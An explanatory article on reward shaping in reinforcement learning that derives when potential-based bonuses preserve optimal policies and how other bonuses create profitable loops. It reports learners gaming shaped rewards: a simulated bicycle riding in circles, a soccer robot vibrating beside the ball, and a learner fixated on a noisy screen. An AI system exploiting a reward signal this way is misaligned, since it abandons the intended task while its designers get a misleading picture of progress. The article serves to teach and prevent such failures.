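# Reward shaping that misleads learners: how added rewards create unprofitable loops

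## Rewards, policies and the practice of reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task to help a learner master it sooner. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numerical rewards as feedback. Designers shape rewards because many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an untrained learner may never get that far. A well-known problem is that some extra rewards make it worthwhile for the learner to repeat a sequence of moves that makes no progress on the task.

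A learner is in a corridor, three steps from a goal that gives 10 points and ends the task. The designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal and subtracts nothing for a step away. Walking straight to the goal earns 13 points. Stepping forward and back earns 1 point every second step for as long as the task runs, and has earned 14 points by the 27th step. Which of these the learner does depends on how much weight it gives distant rewards relative to near ones, and a precise answer needs a few definitions.

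### States, actions and values

Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) defines an MDP by six elements: the states the learner can be in, the actions it can attempt, the rewards, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after a given action), a discount factor, and a distribution of starting states. In the corridor, the states are positions and the actions are "forward" and "back". Every action succeeds, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. Before the designer adds anything, the reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This original reward is called the task reward and is written R(s, a, s′) because it may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

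"Markov" refers to the restriction that the best decision depends only on the current state, not on what came before it. The pacing learner's state is only its position, so a step forward from the starting position earns 1 point the hundredth time, just as it did the first time.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. To compare two policies one adds up the rewards that each brings in, after multiplying every reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the walk to the goal brings task rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and their discounted sum is

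0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. It is an expectation because transitions may be random. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. In the corridor, the position next to the goal has a value of 10 under the optimal policy, the position before it has 9, and the starting position has 8.1.

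Each of these numbers follows from the one after it, and the Bellman equation is the general form of that relation. With V∗(s) for the value of state s under an optimal policy,

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V∗(s′) ].

The action value, Q∗(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. In each state, an optimal policy chooses the action with the largest action value.

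Suppose now that the starting position also has a side door, which gives 2 points and ends the task. Going through the door has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. Stepping forward gives no immediate reward but leads to a position with a value of 9, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A learner that looked only at the next reward would take the door. A designer's bonus can make a bad action attractive in the same way, because the learner gets the bonus immediately but loses later rewards by ending up in a worse state.

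### Why the goal alone is often not enough

A reinforcement learner cannot simply solve the Bellman equation because, as Laud stresses, it doesn't know the effects of its actions or the value of those effects until it has tried them. If the only reward is at the goal, the learner has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything about how to get there. If that takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, a learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

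After its first success, the learner must still work out which of its many decisions deserve the credit. This problem is called temporal credit assignment, and Laud considers it perhaps the biggest challenge of all. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, illustrates it with a learner that must balance a pole on a moving cart and whose only feedback is a penalty for crashing. Until the bad value of the crash has spread back to earlier states, a pole at a steep angle seems no worse than an upright one.

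Having more states makes both problems worse. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state, so twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million states. Laud notes that the standard methods had to visit every state repeatedly. In a 1996 survey that he quotes, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore concluded that researchers would have to give up learning from a blank slate and build in some bias.

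Designers usually know something about the task that could help the learner. In chess, the natural reward is the win or the loss, but any player can tell long before the end that some positions are better than others. In the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora (2017) describes the technique as a way to turn such knowledge into more frequent feedback, which is most useful early on, before the learner has tried the promising moves.

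### From animal training to robots

The idea came from psychology, where the standard definition of shaping is the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response (Fernandez, 2020, *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*). The trainer first rewards a rough version of the behaviour, then only progressively better versions. B. F. Skinner had written about successive approximation in 1938, but *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004) dates his first attempt to shape a response by hand to 1943. On the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, Skinner and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, taught a pigeon to swat a small wooden ball down a toy bowling alley. According to Fernandez, the word "shaping" first appeared later, in Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals".

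Fauna, one of the sheep in Fernandez's experiment, shows how the procedure works. She avoided people, and the goal was to get her to let a trainer brush her. The steps included moving towards the trainer, standing within 3 metres and standing within 1.5 metres. The trainer rewarded her at first by walking away, and later with food. An attempt to skip ahead to eating from the hand failed. Going up one step at a time worked, and Fauna accepted the brush in 29 of the last 30 trials. In the middle of the training, when the required distance alternated between 3 and 1.5 metres, she typically came only as close as each trial required. The trainer made progress by no longer rewarding steps she had already mastered.

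Computer versions of shaping tend not to adjust the rewards as the learner progresses. In Parr's example, an owner teaches a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Parr remarks that constantly adjusting the rewards may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but doubts that it is practical or desirable with robots and algorithms. With an algorithm, it is simplest to set all the rewards at the start and leave them in place. But if the dog kept getting a biscuit every time it entered the closet, it would have a good reason to keep walking in and out instead of fetching the slippers.

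Roboticists took up shaping in the 1990s. Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto proposed it in 1992 as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. In *Robot shaping* (1994), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti trained simulated and real robots to coordinate simple responses. They got their best results when both the robot's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour they wanted. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their later book, Shalizi points out that they took the word "shaping" and the vocabulary of reinforcement from Skinner. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) followed animal training more closely and modelled shaping as the gradual editing of a robot's innate sequences of actions.

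Maja Matarić's work bears most directly on the corridor, because she put the guidance into the reward function. In the experiments in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (Matarić, 1994), up to four mobile robots learned to collect pucks and carry them home. Four yes-or-no conditions (whether the robot has a puck, is at home or is near an intruder, and whether it is night) give 16 situations, and in each the robot had to choose among a handful of behaviours such as searching, homing and resting. Matarić (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, concedes that this should be easy to learn in theory, but the robots could not explore the 16 situations quickly or evenly amid sensor noise and other moving robots. She found delayed reward insufficient for the task.

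Her remedy had two parts. She rewarded several events separately and added up the payments, so that a robot which happened to avoid an obstacle just as it reached home received both rewards. She also introduced progress estimators, functions that give feedback while the robot is still on its way to a goal. One of them has the form

- i, with i > 0, if the robot makes progress,
- j, with j < 0, if it loses ground,
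- 0 otherwise.

If progress is measured by distance to home, a robot with a puck is rewarded for moving toward home and penalized for moving away. The corridor's designer left out the penalty. Including it may not be enough, because the formula determines only the signs of the reward i and the penalty j, not their sizes. One step forward and one step back together earn i + j, which is still positive whenever the reward outweighs the penalty.

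Matarić compared her full scheme with a version that had no progress estimators and with ordinary Q-learning (a standard learning method), which rewarded the robot only for dropping a puck at home. She argued that such built-in knowledge makes learning possible in noisy physical settings and speeds it up elsewhere. She measured the percentage of the correct policy that the robots had learned, averaged over twenty trials. This required knowing the right behaviour in advance, so she could also aim the rewards at it. The experiment is evidence that good guidance helps, but it does not test what happens when the guidance is slightly wrong.

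### What the learner receives

The extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning is a pseudo-reward, F(s, a, s′); many authors call it a shaping reward. Added to the task reward, it gives the shaped reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′).

Only this sum reaches the learner. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action and corrects it after every step:

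Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r′ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r′ is the shaped reward from that step and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Let all the estimates start at 0 and let α be 0.1. The learner's first step forward in the corridor pays 1 point, and the estimate for "forward" rises to 0.1. Without the pseudo-reward, every estimate would stay at 0 until the learner stumbled on the goal, so the bonus does give it a direction from the very first step. But r′ is a single number. Nothing in the update separates a point that the task pays from a point that the designer put there as a hint.

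A learner that learns well will therefore settle on the policy with the largest discounted sum of shaped rewards. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, walking to the goal yields a sum of 10.81 and pacing back and forth over the first step yields 5.26, so the learner walks to the goal. With γ = 0.99, walking yields 12.77 and pacing yields 50.25, so the learner paces, even though pacing brings no reward in the original task. More training would not fix this, because even a perfect learner would pace forever under these shaped rewards.

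According to Parr, a pseudo-reward should preserve the original task's optimal policy and make the task easier to solve. The robot builders of the 1990s had mostly worried about making the task easier. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a seminar presentation by Klassen (2016), describes the general practice as learning a policy on the modified rewards and then using it on the original task, "with varying results". The most famous bad result was a simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

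The loop in the corridor is easy to fix because the designer can see it and penalize the step back. A task with a million states has far more loops than anyone can inspect, and a safe pseudo-reward would have to rule out every harmful one. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures to pseudo-rewards that were not potential-based, meaning that they were not differences between numbers assigned to states. The general question is which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged in every task.

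## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a pseudo-reward is safe in every task if it equals the discounted change in some score attached to the states, and that no other pseudo-reward has this guarantee. The score is a potential function Φ, which assigns one number to each state. A pseudo-reward F is potential-based if

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

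for every state s, action a and next state s′. The action does not appear on the right-hand side, so the learner gets the same pseudo-reward for going from s to s′ whichever action takes it there.

### The theorem

The theorem, which has two parts, assumes finite sets of states and actions and a discount factor below 1. It also assumes that the designer chooses the added reward F without knowing the transition probabilities or the task reward R.

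- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, then for all transition probabilities and all task rewards, the policies that are optimal for R + F are exactly those that are optimal for R.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, the shaped reward makes a policy optimal that is not optimal for R.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the sums of rewards could be infinite, so Klassen lists further conditions. There must be a state that the learner can never leave and in which it earns nothing more. Every policy must reach that state with probability 1, and the state's potential must be 0. Ng, Harada and Russell state that the necessity half of the theorem holds "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", so it may not apply when the designer knows more about the task.

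### Why differences of potential cancel out

Suppose the learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted pseudo-rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends remain. After T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 while Φ(s_T) stays bounded, so the pseudo-rewards over an endless path add up to −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on where the path began, so the learner's choices can't change it. Because this holds for every path, it also holds on average over random paths. The value of a state s therefore falls by Φ(s) under every policy, and the ranking of the policies stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

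In the corridor, let A be the starting position, B the next one and C the one beside the goal. Give them potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The goal gets 0, as every terminal state must, for reasons explained below. With γ = 0.9 the pseudo-rewards are:

| Step | γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 2 − 1 | 0.8 |
| C to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 2 | −2 |
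| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | −1 |

Walking from A to the goal earns a discounted added reward of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−2) = 0. Pacing between A and B earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 on every round trip. Both totals equal −Φ(A), so the two policies differ only in task reward, which is 8.1 for walking and 0 for pacing.

The learner still gets 0.9 for its first step forward, long before it has found the goal. A potential can therefore guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential has the same effect as changing the learner's starting value estimates. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed during training.

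### Why no other pseudo-reward is safe in every task

Proving necessity requires a counterexample for every added reward F that is not potential-based. One way to find one is to look for two routes to the same state that differ in added reward.

If two actions lead from s to s′ with different pseudo-rewards, those actions are the two routes. Otherwise F depends only on s and s′. Choose any state e as the end of the journey, where the learner then stays for ever. Let D(s) be the discounted total of pseudo-rewards for going straight from s to e and staying there. A learner that goes from s to e by way of s′ collects F(s, s′) + γD(s′) instead. If these two totals were equal for every choice of s and s′, then

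F(s, s′) = D(s) − γD(s′),

and F would be potential-based with Φ = −D. Since it is not, at least one pair s, s′ gives unequal totals. Let Δ be the difference, and suppose the route through s′ has the larger total.

We can build a task around this pair in which the learner can go from s to either e or s′, and from s′ only to e. The task reward is Δ/2 for going straight from s to e and 0 for everything else, so the direct route is optimal. Under the shaped reward, the route through s′ gets Δ more added reward than the direct route but misses the task reward of Δ/2. It is therefore better by Δ/2, and the optimal policy under the shaped reward is wrong for the original task. If the route through s′ has the smaller total of added rewards, the same argument works with the task reward of Δ/2 on that route instead.

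In two special cases, s = s′ and s = e, the longer route returns to a state it has already visited. Because a policy depends only on the current state, it would make the same choice on each return. The comparison is then between repeating the move for ever and never making it, and the totals still differ.

This proof allows any transition to be possible, including a jump from one end of a building to the other. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that the original necessity proof likewise relied on handcrafted MDPs. Designers usually know more about which transitions are possible. They may know that a robot moves on a grid and be unsure only about the walls and the noise. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that such knowledge often doesn't make any more pseudo-rewards safe. They fix a list of transitions that could occur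 and leave the probabilities open. They assume that whenever two next states are possible from the same state, different actions could lead to them, so the learner might be able to choose between them. Under that condition, the only bounded pseudo-rewards that are safe in every task consistent with the list are still the potential-based ones. They leave open whether an even weaker condition would be enough.

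### Harmless failures, detours and loops

A pseudo-reward that is not potential-based misleads the learner in some task, but it may be harmless in a particular one. The original corridor bonus of 1 point per step forward does no harm when γ = 0.9 and the goal is worth 10 points. If the goal is worth only 3 points, walking to it earns a shaped total of 5.14 and pacing back and forth earns 5.26, so the learner paces. A successful experiment with such a bonus shows only that it works for that goal and discount factor, both of which may change.

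A pseudo-reward can also mislead a learner without creating a loop. Suppose a delivery robot can go straight to its charging station or pass through a hall on the way. The task gives 1 point for going straight and none for going through the hall, but the designer has added a bonus of 2 points for entering the hall, perhaps because other errands lead through it. The robot takes the detour and loses a point of task reward, even though it never visits the same place twice. If the task gave 3 points for going straight, the same bonus would do no harm.

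A loop can lose much more task reward than a detour. Compared with the best policy for the task, a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward can lose no more task reward than it gains in pseudo-reward, because the gain must make up for the loss. On the detour through the hall, the robot collects the 2-point bonus once, so it can lose at most 2 points. If it could step in and out of the hall forever, with a bonus on every second step and γ = 0.99, the bonuses would add up to 2/(1 − 0.99²), or about 100 points. The robot could then give up almost 100 points of task reward.

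### Testing a pseudo-reward without knowing the potential

Designers often write down a pseudo-reward F without a potential in mind, but they can test whether a suitable one exists. If γ is below 1, F is bounded, and the learner can always make another move, then F is potential-based, with a bounded potential, exactly when all endless paths from the same state have the same discounted total of pseudo-rewards. Jenner and colleagues call such a reward function conservative, after the force fields in physics where the energy needed to move between two points is the same along every path.

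The cancellation above proves one direction, since every endless path from s has the total −Φ(s). For the other direction, suppose all endless paths from s share the total C(s). One of them steps to s′ and continues from there, so

C(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γC(s′).

Rearranging this gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = −C. The test therefore also gives the potential of each state, which is minus the total the learner collects from that state, whatever actions it takes.

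A single pair of unequal paths is enough to fail a pseudo-reward. The original corridor bonus fails at once, because with γ = 0.9 the bonuses for pacing add up to 5.26 and those for walking to the goal only to 2.71. Passing the test seems to require a check of infinitely many paths, but there is a shortcut for tasks in which the learner can undo every move. Let k(s) be the discounted pseudo-reward for a trip from s to a neighbouring state and straight back. If k(s) is the same for all neighbours of s, and this holds in every state, then for neighbours s and s′

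k(s) = F(s, s′) + γF(s′, s) and k(s′) = F(s′, s) + γF(s, s′).

Solving these two equations gives F(s, s′) = [k(s) − γk(s′)]/(1 − γ²), which is potential-based with Φ = −k/(1 − γ²). Comparing there-and-back trips is therefore enough. From position B, a step forward and back earns 1 under the original bonus, while a step back and forward earns 0.9, so the bonus fails again. Jenner and colleagues prove a related result for pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end, which they call diamonds.

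The potential has to be bounded. Suppose a learner starts in the middle of an endless line, chooses left or right, and can then only move further out. A bonus of 1 for the first step to the right changes what is best, since the total is 1 on the right and 0 on the left. Yet this bonus is a difference of potentials, with a potential of 0 in the middle and on the whole left side, and 1/γ, 1/γ², 1/γ³ and so on along the right. These numbers grow as fast as the discounting shrinks them, so γᵀΦ(s_T) stays at 1 forever on the right. This cannot happen with finitely many states, because the potential is then always bounded.

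### Loops do not have to add up to zero

The discounted total of the pseudo-rewards must be the same for every endless path from a given state. The theorem is sometimes summarised as the rule that pseudo-rewards must add up to zero around every loop, but this is true of every potential-based pseudo-reward only when there is no discounting. With γ below 1, the plain sum around a loop is −(1 − γ) times the sum of the potentials of its states, which is usually not zero. In the table above, the step from A to B earns 0.9 and the step back earns −1, so the loop adds up to −0.1, yet the pseudo-reward is safe. The discounted total from B is −1 both for a learner that walks to the goal and for one that paces for ever.

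The rule also fails in a more dangerous way, because a pseudo-reward can add up to zero around every loop and still mislead the learner. Matarić's progress estimator seems to call for a reward and a penalty of equal size, which in the corridor would be 1 point for a step forward and −1 for a step back. But the penalty comes one step after the reward, so it is discounted to −0.9. Each round trip from A is therefore worth 0.1, and pacing back and forth for ever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.53.

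Suppose the goal is closed and the only task reward left is 0.5 for going through a side door at A. Going through the door is best for the task, but pacing is worth more once the added reward is counted, so an optimal learner ignores the door. Grześ states more generally that the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the optimal policy only for suitable transition probabilities.

A potential that rises by the same amount at each step therefore produces unequal rewards. In the table, the learner earns 0.9 for its first step of progress and 0.8 for its second, because discounting reduces the reward more when the learner leaves a state with a higher potential.

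### When the task ends

The proof of sufficiency follows paths that never stop, but most training runs consist of episodes that do. If an episode stops after N steps in state s_N, its pseudo-rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when the learner stops, so it can change the best policy. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first has no task reward and a potential of 1000, while the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The learner therefore prefers the first whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. The added reward changes the best policy here even though it has the form the theorem requires and creates no loop.

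The theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the learner stays in a terminal state g for ever. Each further step there has a pseudo-reward of γΦ(g) − Φ(g), which is negative if Φ(g) is positive. The discounted sum of these pseudo-rewards is −Φ(g), which cancels the amount left over on arrival. A program that stops the episode at g leaves them out, so that amount is never cancelled.

Grześ proposes setting the potential of every terminal state to 0. In his example, both endings then have a pseudo-reward of 0 and the learner chooses the 100 points. He had earlier suggested setting the pseudo-reward of the final step to 0, but that does not help because the states just before the end could have the same unequal potentials. The condition also covers episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. The state in which the learner stops has a potential of 0 for that episode, even if it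 has another potential when the learner passes through it mid-episode.

Without discounting, all terminal states can share any constant potential, since every episode then gains the same amount at its end. With γ below 1, the gain depends on the episode's length, so a shared nonzero potential can change which behaviour is best. For example, a potential of 10 with γ = 0.9 adds 8.1 to an episode of two steps and 7.29 to one of three, which favours the shorter episode regardless of the task.

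In the Brown University slides, Parr suggests a shaping function for the learner that balances a pole on a cart, based on how far the pole leans from upright. If the potential is minus the angle, the learner is penalised as soon as the pole leans further. If a crash ends the episode and has a potential of 0, the last step brings a small positive pseudo-reward. This only cancels the earlier penalties for leaning, though it can look like a reward for crashing. Removing it would add a penalty for crashing that is not part of the task.

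With several learners, the leftover term can create new stable outcomes. Grześ considers a two-player game with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10. In the original game, the players never settle on −10 because one of them could do better by changing its own move. Giving the final state worth −10 a large enough potential makes both players settle on it.

### A constant bonus for every step

The simplest pseudo-reward adds the same number c at every step. In a task that never ends, this leaves the best behaviour unchanged because every path collects the same extra discounted total, c/(1 − γ). It therefore passes the equal-totals test, and its potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every state. For example, giving a robot that patrols a building forever 1 extra point per step does not change its best patrol.

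In a task that ends at a goal, the terminal state would have this potential too, although it needs a potential of 0. A learner one step from a 10-point goal gets 10 + c if it finishes and c/(1 − γ) if it stays away for ever. Staying away is better when

c > 10(1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.9, this requires a bonus of more than 1.11 per step. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.11 per step is too much, although it is about one hundredth of what the goal is worth.

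Designers often add a negative constant to the reward for every step so that the learner finishes sooner, but this can also make the learner end the task without reaching the goal. Suppose the corridor again has a side door at the start that gives 2 points and ends the task, and every step subtracts 4 points. With γ = 0.9, leaving by the door has a shaped total of 2 − 4 = −2, while walking to the goal has 8.1 − 10.84 = −2.74. The learner takes the door, although the goal's discounted reward without the penalty is about four times the door's.

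### What becomes safe when the task is known

For a single task with known transition probabilities, many more changes to the reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the full set in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their definition of a potential function already requires it to be 0 at terminal states.

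A designer can move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, the designer can add 5 points for reaching X and subtract 5 for reaching Y. No policy gains from this, even if the added reward is not potential-based.

More generally, a new reward R′ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged exactly when there is a function Ψ on the states such that, for every state s and action a,

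E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. E stands for the average over possible next states, and Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function under the new reward. In the corridor this permits a penalty on the step back with no bonus on the step forward. Such a penalty is not potential-based, but stepping back was never optimal there, and making a bad action worse does no damage.

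To use this freedom, the designer has to know which actions are optimal, which is what the learner is meant to find out. The freedom also depends on one set of transition probabilities. If the action above starts leading to X nine times in ten, the bonus of 5 and the penalty of 5 no longer balance, and the action gains 4 points on average. Skalse and colleagues show that if the probabilities change for every state and action, a change to the reward that was harmless before can make any policy optimal. Moving from training in a simulator to a real machine also changes the probabilities, though usually by less. A potential-based pseudo-reward would still leave the best behaviour unchanged, because its total does not depend on the transition probabilities.

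## How an added reward can make going round in circles pay

A corridor of two cells is enough to work out when looping earns more than reaching the goal. The far cell leads to the near cell, and the near cell leads to a goal that gives 10 points and ends the task. As before, the designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal and subtracts nothing for a step away.

From the near cell, finishing at once is worth 11 points: 10 for the goal and 1 for the step. The learner can also step back, which earns nothing, and then forward again, which earns 1 point one step later. If it goes on like this for ever, the bonuses add up to

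γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of rewards from looping is 4.7, so finishing is better. With γ = 0.99, the sum is 49.7, more than four times the value of finishing. Looping becomes better than finishing near γ = 0.956, so raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.96 would stop a learner from ever reaching the goal.

One might expect the learner to collect a few bonuses first and then finish. Let L be the value of pacing for ever. Pacing for n round trips and then finishing is worth

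L + (11 − L)γ²ⁿ,

which moves from 11 towards L as n grows. If L is above 11, one more round trip is always an improvement, and the learner never leaves. Pacing is then an unprofitable loop: the shaped reward favours it although another policy, walking to the goal, earns more task reward.

If the designer uses a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, the potential is −2 in the far cell, −1 in the near cell and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the step from the far cell to the near one earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, slightly more than the original bonus. The step back earns −0.98. A round trip from the near cell is worth −0.98 + 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.0199, and repeating it forever is worth 0.0199/(1 − 0.99²) = 1. Finishing is still worth 11, so the gap is 10 points, as in the original task.

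| Reward received | Finish | Pace for ever, γ = 0.9 | Pace for ever, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| With 1 point per step forward | 11 | 4.7 | 49.7 |
| With Φ = −distance | 11 | 1 | 1 |

### When a loop beats leaving it

Suppose one round of a loop takes k steps and its rewards have a discounted sum of b. Let E be the value of leaving in the best way, including any bonuses on the way out. Going round once and then leaving is worth b + γᵏE, which is more than E when

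b > (1 − γᵏ)E, or equivalently b/(1 − γᵏ) > E.

The left side of the second form is the value of going round for ever, so a single round is worth taking exactly when endless rounds are. The right side of the first form is what the learner loses by leaving k steps later. In the two-cell corridor with γ = 0.99, the learner loses 0.0199 × 11 = 0.22 points to delay on each round trip and gains 0.99.

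As γ approaches 1, delaying the goal loses less reward, so a smaller bonus is enough to create a loop. Pacing beats the 10-point goal only if the bonus per forward step exceeds 2.68 points at γ = 0.9, 0.21 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999. A bonus that looks negligible next to the goal can therefore create a loop for a learner with a long horizon. A smaller or more distant final reward also reduces the bonus needed, because it lowers E.

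Penalizing the learner for undoing progress lowers b instead. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.78 for the step back would be enough to make finishing the better choice. If the goal were worth only 1 point, the penalty would have to be above 0.95.

Where the learner loops also depends on the bonuses. In a longer corridor, walking forward earns a point on every step and pacing only on every second step, so walking is better until the learner nears the goal. The best policy under the shaped reward is to walk almost to the goal and pace in front of it, which would look as if the learner were about to succeed. In the three-step corridor with γ = 0.99, this policy is worth 50.75 from the start, compared with 50.25 for pacing over the first step.

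### Progress that costs nothing to undo

The bicycle is the standard example of a one-sided progress bonus. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a learner the task of keeping a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away.

In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) describes a learner that, in the balancing stage, sensed the lean of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, and could turn the bars or shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Across 40 learners, the bicycle fell an average of about 500 times before it stayed up for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped. Circling earned nothing extra at this stage because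 no direction was better than any other.

When the learner was also rewarded for progress towards the goal, it rode in a loop and kept collecting that reward, according to *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes small circles that brought "infinite reward". With γ below 1, no loop can bring infinite reward, but a loop only has to be worth more than leaving it. Neither retelling gives the number of runs that ended in circles, so they don't show how common the fault was.

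The bonus alone may not explain the circling. Suppose the bonus is proportional to the distance gained and the goal is far away. In one lap of a circle with diameter D, the bicycle gets D metres closer to the goal, moves D metres away again without penalty, and covers πD metres. Its bonus per metre ridden is therefore about 32% of what it would earn by riding straight at the goal, whatever the size of the circle. The straight ride stops earning the bonus when it ends, but circling can continue. Ignoring discounting and the reward at the goal, circling would earn more than a straight ride of 1,000 metres only after about 3,100 metres.

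A learner that could steer equally well in any direction would thus ride to the goal first and circle in front of it, like the learner in the long corridor. A learner that circled far from the goal had probably learned to stay upright in a curve before it could ride straight. The bonus then gave this partial skill enough reward for the learner to keep using it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues built a simpler version of the bicycle problem in which they could measure the effect. Their learner started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. Each episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. They added 1 point for every move right or down and nothing for moves left or up, with γ = 0.99. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the learner with this bonus got worse as training went on, because it discovered the loop and headed for the goal less and less. When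 they converted the same advice into a potential-based form, the learner learned significantly faster than one without advice, so the harm came from how they had added the advice rather than from the advice itself.

By the inequality, pacing next to the goal is better than finishing if the goal's reward is less than 48.7 points, because pacing is worth 49.7 points and finishing is worth the goal's reward plus 1. There may have been an even better loop, because the learner got the bonus for choosing the action, whichever cell it was in. If a move into the outer wall leaves the learner where it is, as is usual in grid worlds, it can stand in the bottom row, keep choosing "down" and earn a point on every step. That is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so finishing would be better only if the goal's reward were more than 99.

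### Subgoals that pay every time

Ng, Harada and Russell reported a second case, which they got from David Andre and Astro Teller. A soccer-playing robot received a bonus for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. As Forbes and colleagues retell it, the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

This loop is about as short as possible. If the robot touches the ball on every second step and γ = 0.99, touching it forever is worth about 50 times the bonus for one touch. A bonus of one fiftieth of the reward for a goal would therefore make endless touching worth as much as scoring immediately and ending the task. Like the bicycle anecdote, this one includes no figures, so we can't tell how large the real bonus was.

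Around that time, Andre and Teller were working on a team for the simulation league of the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. They used genetic programming, which breeds new programs from those that score best, and their scoring function rewarded good play even without a goal. If the vibrating player came from that work, it did not learn step by step from rewards. The arithmetic would still apply, with the length of the match in place of the discount factor, because selection by total score also favours a player that collects the same bonus many times.

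Even a bonus for novelty can reward repetition. Designers often base such a bonus on the error of a second network that tries to predict what the learner will see. A familiar place becomes predictable, so the bonus there fades and a loop through it earns less on each round. But a screen of flashing random images never becomes predictable, so the bonus for watching it doesn't fade. Burda and colleagues put such a screen in a simulated maze to demonstrate the problem, and Forbes and colleagues describe how a learner can become "addicted" to watching it. Forbes and colleagues also mention a programmer who ran into the same problem by accident while training a learner to play Pokémon, where the bushes are drawn with enough visual noise to keep the bonus coming.

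### Bonuses for staying in the task

A learner earns a survival bonus on every step without making a round trip, so k = 1. As shown earlier, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.11 points per step is enough to keep a learner away from a 10-point goal. Whether such a bonus is harmful depends on what ends the task.

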